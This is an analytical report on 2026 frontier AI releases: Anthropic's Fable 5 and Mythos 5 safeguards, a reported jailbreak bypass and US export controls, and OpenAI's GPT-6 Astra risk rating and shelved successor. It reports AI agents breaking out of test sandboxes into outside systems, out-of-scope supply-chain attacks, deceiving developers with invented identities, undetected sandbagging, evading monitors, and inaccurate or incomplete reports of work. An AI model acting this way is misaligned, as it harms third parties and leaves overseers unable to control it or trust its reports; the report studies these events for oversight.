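Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but adds classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model, and frontier AI development. Blocked requests usually go to the older Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) accordingly described the public version as blocked from cybersecurity tasks.

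The gap between the scores of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 therefore shows the effect of the safeguards. In its system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at skills like developing exploits, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. When the company blocked the requests it would otherwise have sent to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 made no progress on its hacking tests.

Those tests didn't include attempts to get round the safeguards, and the evidence about such attempts is less complete. Anthropic reported that outside testers in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. An outside partner tried harmful single requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. The safeguards were evidently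 strong, though a patient attacker might still have got past them.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the two versions also have different users. If Mythos 5 causes little harm, that may be because its users are vetted, whereas Fable 5 relies much more on its classifiers. Comparing incident counts for the two versions would therefore not show how much the classifiers reduce harm.

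How much the general release added to the risk from hacking depends on how many users evade the safeguards, since blocked users still get help from Opus 4.8. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people attempt an attack, that Opus 4.8 raises their chance of success by 2 percentage points, and that Mythos 5 would raise it by 4. This example ignores the safeguards on Opus 4.8 itself.

| Share who evade Fable 5's safeguards | Extra successes | Increase over Opus 4.8 alone |
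|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | None |
| 1% | 20.2 | 1% |
| 10% | 22 | 10% |
| 100% | 40 | 100% |

### Why June doesn't settle April

Anthropic's sale of Fable 5 to everyone in June does not show that Mythos Preview was safe to release in April, even though the model had not become less dangerous. Anthropic found Mythos 5 modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

But in June Anthropic released the model with safeguards that Mythos Preview didn't have. In April its cybersecurity classifiers for Mythos Preview only monitored requests. Anthropic said it needed to develop safeguards that block dangerous answers, and that it would first try new ones on a less risky Opus model. In the month before the June launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. The June release is evidence that a model of this kind can be fairly safe with those safeguards, but not much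 evidence about what would have happened without them.

After 9 June, the hacking skills that had worried Anthropic in April were still restricted to vetted partners, so defenders kept their head start.

The pair doesn't prove that the April restriction was necessary, either. Anthropic made Fable 5's safeguards broad so that it could release the model sooner. Perhaps it could have released Mythos Preview in April with even cruder blocks on everything related to security. To find out, someone would have had to test Mythos Preview with the safeguards that existed at the time.

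Anthropic at least named its condition in advance. In April it said general release depended on better safeguards, and in June it gave them as the reason for the release. However, it never said how strong they had to be, and it decided for itself when they were good enough.

### Biology, misalignment and competitors

The change in biology was less reassuring than the change in hacking. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the company's threshold for novel biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic (2026) concedes that the model can probably speed up well-funded expert teams and materially raise their chances of success. The company therefore had Opus 4.8 answer most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5.

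That protects against ordinary users but not against theft. Anthropic thought that a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's unrestricted biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were prioritizing this.

The general release also created new ways for the model to cause harm on its own. Once staff at other AI developers or in governments could use it, a misaligned model could in principle undermine their research or decisions. Anthropic still rated the overall risk as very low. Both versions have the same weights, so these risks came from the wider access.

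One of the new safeguards also served Anthropic's business. The company blocks Fable 5 from helping to develop frontier AI because this help could speed up competitors who may be less careful. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, describes both competitive and safety motives as possible and the restriction as legitimate either way.

The commentary objects to Anthropic's original plan to alter requests and steer the model without telling the user in a narrow set of cases. After strong criticism, Anthropic switched within 48 hours to a visible handover to Opus 4.8. It noted the revision in the card's change log on 11 June, so a record of the safeguards made on launch day would have been out of date by then.

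The 9 June decision was mainly a change in safeguards and policy. Capability risk rose somewhat and is very unlikely to have fallen. Residual risk probably rose slightly too, because Anthropic made a more capable model public, but confidence in this can only be moderate without a good estimate of how many people could evade the safeguards.

### 12 June: the export-control directive

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at once, so it cut off everyone.

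These were really two decisions, since the government had restricted only foreigners. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticises the use of export controls, because enforcing them depends on physical checkpoints and tracked goods, and a model running on a company's servers involves neither. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

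The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out, but reporters saw copies. Reuters reporter Freifeld (2026) wrote that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models or obtain them through others. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department declined to comment.

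Anthropic said the same night that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The two accounts are compatible, because Lutnick named the people he was worried about but apparently did not identify anything that had made the models more dangerous since Tuesday.

An administration official gave a fuller explanation in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that Anthropic hadn't paused the release when the government asked it to. Anthropic said the bypass concerned Fable 5. That makes more sense, because Anthropic had already lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 for its partners, leaving little to bypass.

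Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the finding justified the order. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company also said it had reviewed what it believed to be the underlying report and found a few simple, minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier model releases. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to use a fair and transparent legal process.

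### What the order's scope suggests

Three explanations for the order lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What the government would restrict | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm about the bypass | Fable 5, for all users | A fix for the bypass |
| Fear of foreign military use | Both models, for foreign users | Evidence that these users can't reach the dangerous abilities |
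| Conflict with Anthropic | Whatever puts pressure on the company | Concessions by the company |

The scope of the order best fits a fear of foreign military use. An official worried only about the bypass would have had no reason to include Mythos 5, or to let Americans keep using an unpatched Fable 5. But the timing suggests that the bypass mattered too, since the government had known about the models' abilities for weeks and acted only after it learned of the report. Most likely, the bypass made officials take a general worry about foreign use more seriously.

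Politics may have contributed to the export controls. Anthropic was already on a Pentagon blacklist, and the administration blamed the company's "recklessness" for them, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the bureau responsible for export controls, had told a House committee that other agencies did not review the decision and that the law did not require them to. A rushed decision is as consistent with alarm about a new danger as with a dispute with the company, so it does little to distinguish between them.

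The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from the partners Glasswing was meant to help. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so the partners may have been able to go back to Mythos Preview.

The models had not changed in those three days, so their capability risk was almost certainly the same. The government changed the policy after learning that the safeguards could be bypassed, which raised its estimate of residual risk. The actual risk from the two models fell sharply once nobody could use them. Whether the new information justified such a strong response is much harder to judge, because the public has seen neither Amazon's report nor the government's assessment of it.

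### 1 July: the return

The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that the decision followed an evaluation of the risks of diversion "now presented" by the two models. The word "now" suggests he thought the risk had changed since 12 June, but he didn't say how.

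Anthropic gave its own account of Amazon's report on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Several found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could write an equivalent demonstration.

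Anthropic was testing its own product, and it picked the models and judged the results. It didn't say in its announcement how much guidance the weaker models received. The result is still plausible, because others can try the same task with publicly available models.

A more important limit is that Anthropic showed that the flaws in the report were easy to find, not that the bypass could produce only easy results. To settle that, testers would have to use the bypass on tasks that only a model like Mythos 5 can do and see whether Fable 5 completed them. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no such abilities, but it gives no results from a test of this kind.

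Anthropic's argument also resembles the objection to its own claims in April. If a finding is unremarkable because weaker models can reproduce it, the same should apply to Mythos Preview's discoveries. In both cases, the reader needs to know whether the weaker model had to search for the flaw or was told where to look.

### The testing centre and Amazon

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the safeguards before and after the update and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, experts in the department that imposed the controls thought highly of the safeguards that the bypass had called into question. But even very strong safeguards can have a flaw that worries a government.

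Amazon, whose researchers reported the bypass, was also selling Fable 5 and was a Glasswing partner. In its launch notice on 9 June, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, told customers that the model had strong safeguards designed to make it safe for broader use. Amazon therefore had commercial reasons not to exaggerate a problem with Fable 5, which makes it more credible that its researchers reported the bypass in good faith but doesn't show how serious the bypass was. Amazon later reviewed the evidence with Anthropic.

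### What had changed by July

For Fable 5, the most visible change was the new classifier against the reported technique. Residual risk was therefore probably a little lower than in the first days after launch. It was higher than during the suspension because people could use the model again.

The classifier can't be the reason Mythos 5 returned, because Anthropic built it for Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5's partners use their model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic reported no new restriction on what Mythos 5 would do. The government may have become more confident in the vetting of partners, or may have been satisfied with what Anthropic offered in exchange.

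Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These promises could improve safety by helping officials find weaknesses before a release. A company might also make such promises to end a political dispute. The date of the agreement can't show whether safety or ending the dispute mattered more to the government.

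The end of the controls did not fully restore earlier access to Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about when the remaining American and international Glasswing partners could have the model back, which an outsider who recorded only the legal rule would have missed.

The return of Mythos 5 thus looks like a change in policy, perhaps combined with a better understanding of the risk, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Fable 5's residual risk was also slightly lower than on 9 June, though confidence in this is moderate because the classifier targets a single technique. Neither model's capability risk had changed.

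Anthropic loosened some restrictions later in the year. In the September system card for the next versions, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 allows some searches for software flaws that Fable 5 would have blocked. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that model as available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. The newer models matched or exceeded Mythos 5 at hacking in Anthropic's own September tests, so a drop in capability does not explain the looser rules.

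## GPT-6 Astra: a higher risk rating and a wider release

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI gave its Astra model the highest risk rating in its Preparedness Framework, and two days later it began releasing the model to customers. The rating describes what Astra can do, while the release also depended on its safeguards, so the two decisions are consistent. Later that month the company shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved in tests.

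| Date | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test | Knowledge of how the models behave and how well OpenAI contains them |
| 7 August | OpenAI can't rule out the Critical level for Astra | Knowledge of capability, security rules for Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause and keeps its largest run on hold until 28 August | Training rules |
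| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | Knowledge of capability |
| 3 September | The rollout begins | Access and safeguards |
| 20 to 25 September | A research model reaches the internet, and OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | Training rules |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned access |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Model, safeguards and access |

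### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In August, OpenAI had expert opinions and a few days of preliminary test results. It published no scores with that announcement, so outsiders could record only that the company's assessment had changed.

A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

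The benchmark results OpenAI published in September show a clear gain for Astra over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*. On the harder ExploitGym, the scores were 42.4% and 30.3%. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the ExploitBench flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than Sol, using far fewer tokens, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

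No score on a test of known flaws can establish either condition for Critical. The expert-led assessments come much closer to doing so. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. These results are the best support for the firm rating, though OpenAI bases its conclusion on all the evidence. One browser and one operating system are hardly "many" systems, so the rating still required some judgement. But the results fit the plain meaning of the definition and give no sign that OpenAI had begun to read it more loosely.

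The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provided independent support in December, when it published its Zero Energy results. Both Astra models succeeded, while Sol, which OpenAI rates High, did not. The results are relevant mainly to the second condition, because Help Net Security reports that the agents received only an objective and had to devise their own techniques. However, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

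Readers can be highly confident that Astra's capability risk is higher than Sol's, and moderately confident that Astra crossed the Critical threshold as written.

### Safeguards and access at launch

OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that an answer from Astra would have to be almost five times as useful to an attacker as one from Sol for the gain in capability to outweigh the gain in refusals.

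The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement over Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that in tests of this kind, other AI models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly. OpenAI sensibly drew half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training, and Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adapt over several turns. Even so, someone who makes ten independent attempts against a 91.5% refusal rate has a 59% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915^10). The released product should be harder to jailbreak, because the card's jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers OpenAI uses in production.

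Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got Astra on 3 September and that other paying customers were to follow, except those on the cheapest plan. Free users were not due to get it either. The general version refuses to write working exploits, even as demonstrations. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that OpenAI planned to give vetted security specialists fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intends and might block legitimate tasks unrelated to security.

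Astra's capability risk was the same on 4 September as on 2 September. Its residual risk for the public must have risen, since hardly anyone outside OpenAI could use it before. It is less clear whether the public faced more risk from Astra than from Sol, because that depends on how many determined attackers get past all the layers of safeguards.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI tightened many of these safeguards because of a July incident that predated Astra's release and didn't involve Astra. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Gulf News reports that two models under test took part. According to Standart, the main one was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

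A record based on releases would have missed that model, which had no launch, customers or system card. OpenAI judged from later tests that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the breach. If that is right, outsiders were better protected when customers used OpenAI's models than when OpenAI tested them itself.

The monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal coding agents and the main training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and had not monitored every test and training run that used tools. After the breach, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward) and all tests with tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. It also paused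 reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release.

OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the breach, which was evidence about behaviour and containment. The rules it introduced on 7 August responded to evidence about capability. After OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, it added monitoring for everything the model did with tools and required its strictest security for work involving Astra.

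A real incident soon tested the new monitoring. On 20 September a research model in training, which was supposed to work offline, got past the network controls and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Under the August rules, staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If that rule applied here, the monitoring system worked well, but staff stopped the run about two hours late.

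OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after cutting off internet access and having teams of its own agents try to break out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this as of October.

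By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, so the Hugging Face incident was not an isolated case. The number doesn't show that its models were getting worse, because OpenAI had begun a broad review of past activity after July and was bound to find more cases.

### Two opposite findings about Astra's behaviour

OpenAI's and AISI's tests of Astra's behaviour produced very different results. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment that also contained tempting targets outside the assignment. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

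AISI tested the model before its release, also in a simulation, and switched off the classifiers that would normally block attacks. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, although that software was outside the task's scope. The figure was 6.3% for Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope.

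The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If AISI ran each model equally often, the smallest number of runs that fits both percentages is 48 per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Two models equally inclined and able to attack would differ by that much in fewer than 1% of comparisons.

But a completed attack requires ability as well as inclination:

*share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds*

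Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%. These invented numbers would produce roughly the reported figures with no difference in propensity. AISI also found a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity with Astra, so its propensity in this setting probably was higher, but the ratio of 29.2 to 6.3 doesn't measure how much higher.

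According to AISI, the main limitation of its test is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A human supervisor would presumably have refused. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often Astra would attack in supervised use with its safeguards on, though AISI thinks the model might attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

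OpenAI's result has a different weakness. The company designed the test after the Hugging Face breach, so Astra's perfect score may partly reflect training to avoid that kind of failure. On 9 September OpenAI updated the system card to explain how the test relates to Astra's training, and warned that seeing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. AISI then found failures in another setting. The two results are compatible if OpenAI fixed the behaviour it saw in July more thoroughly than the general tendency behind it.

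Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to underperform, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. A model that misbehaves less often can still pose as much risk if the developer catches a smaller share of its misbehaviour.

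### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done. According to Mint, in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or described its actions inaccurately.

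These findings describe propensity, or what the model tends to do when a user gives it an ordinary job. OpenAI didn't say GPT-6.1 Astra had passed a new capability threshold, and it kept selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had already rated Critical. If dangerous hacking ability had been the reason, OpenAI could have restricted the model to vetted security firms, as it did with GPT-6 Astra's strongest functions, but vetting customers doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions.

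The two properties can still be linked. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persist with hard tasks and keeping it within its authority. OpenAI had made progress against what she called "model laziness". A model that gives up easily has fewer opportunities to break rules, so greater persistence could raise both a model's scores and its rate of unauthorised actions.

Outsiders can't judge how far GPT-6.1 Astra missed the standard, because OpenAI gave neither the model's scores nor the scores it would have needed. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects to a private company making it.

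### Rivals, money and public pressure

Misuse risk explains why the general version of Astra refuses to write exploits, but not why OpenAI excluded the free tier and the cheapest plan, since paying a little more doesn't prove good intentions. Price or scarce computing capacity explains that exclusion better. Safety measures may have added to the shortage, because OpenAI monitors all customer tool use with Astra, which it says takes a significant amount of computing.

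Competition is a weaker explanation for the September release. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* notes that Astra came out days after Anthropic's newest models, but such launches are so frequent that the timing is little evidence that competition drove the release. OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks while rivals kept working. Wanting to catch up may have affected when OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient, but only dated internal records could show whether it did.

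OpenAI's fundraising could have been a reason either to release a new flagship in October or to shelve it, because investors might have welcomed the model or feared another scandal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until the following year. The shelving still looks commercially inconvenient, because OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference.

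Public pressure fits the timing much better. In the week before the announcement, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics and reached non-public files. Axadle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI had just apologised for its handling of the incident. Such pressure would make a company especially reluctant to release a model that exceeds its authority, but so would concern about the test results. Knowing when OpenAI obtained those results would help to separate the two explanations, but OpenAI hasn't published the date.

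The pressure explains the earlier Critical rating less well. OpenAI gave that rating weeks before the Australian case became public, and neither its August posts nor its launch posts mention a government order. The Hugging Face breach had made OpenAI's security a public issue by then, and may have made the company more cautious. But AISI's later tests support the rise in capability, which public pressure couldn't have caused.

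OpenAI's treatment of related models also suggests that the problem was specific to GPT-6.1 Astra. The lighter GPT-6.1 Sol was on sale by November, and on 26 October OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, with tests of deception and of respect for restrictions. A shortage of computing capacity could also explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but not lighter models. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, at a price to developers 20% below that of GPT-6 Astra, so a lasting shortage is unlikely. Most probably, OpenAI had a real concern about the model's behaviour, and public pressure made it less willing to accept the risk.

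### GPT-6.2 Astra and the rules since November

GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's other Astra model. In an internal test on recent flaws in Chrome and V8, it ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Both models are rated Critical, the top level, so the rating can't reflect any further rise in capability. In a separate evaluation by the firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

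OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky cybersecurity requests at the same time, and acknowledged that this makes GPT-6.2 Astra less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement.

Its behaviour is less reassuring. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra more often omits obstacles it met from descriptions of its work, resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and shows more signs of recognising when someone is testing it. OpenAI adjusted the refusals and is investigating the omissions. It gave poor reporting to users as one reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 may well report more fully than GPT-6.1 did, but without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI improved the model enough or lowered its requirements.

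On 18 November OpenAI described how it now contains its models at different stages. During training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Once people use the model for practical work, it relies more on the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, which does not commit it to a review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed in September that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company is still working towards a full safety case of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Its planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework is also meant to cover training.

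When AISI published its Zero Energy results in December, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said the public version has stricter safeguards and requires an additional security review for wider access. Its reply is consistent with AISI's results, because the institute had switched the safeguards off to measure capability, while OpenAI was describing how much of that capability the public can reach. Testing OpenAI's claim would require attacking the released version with its safeguards on.
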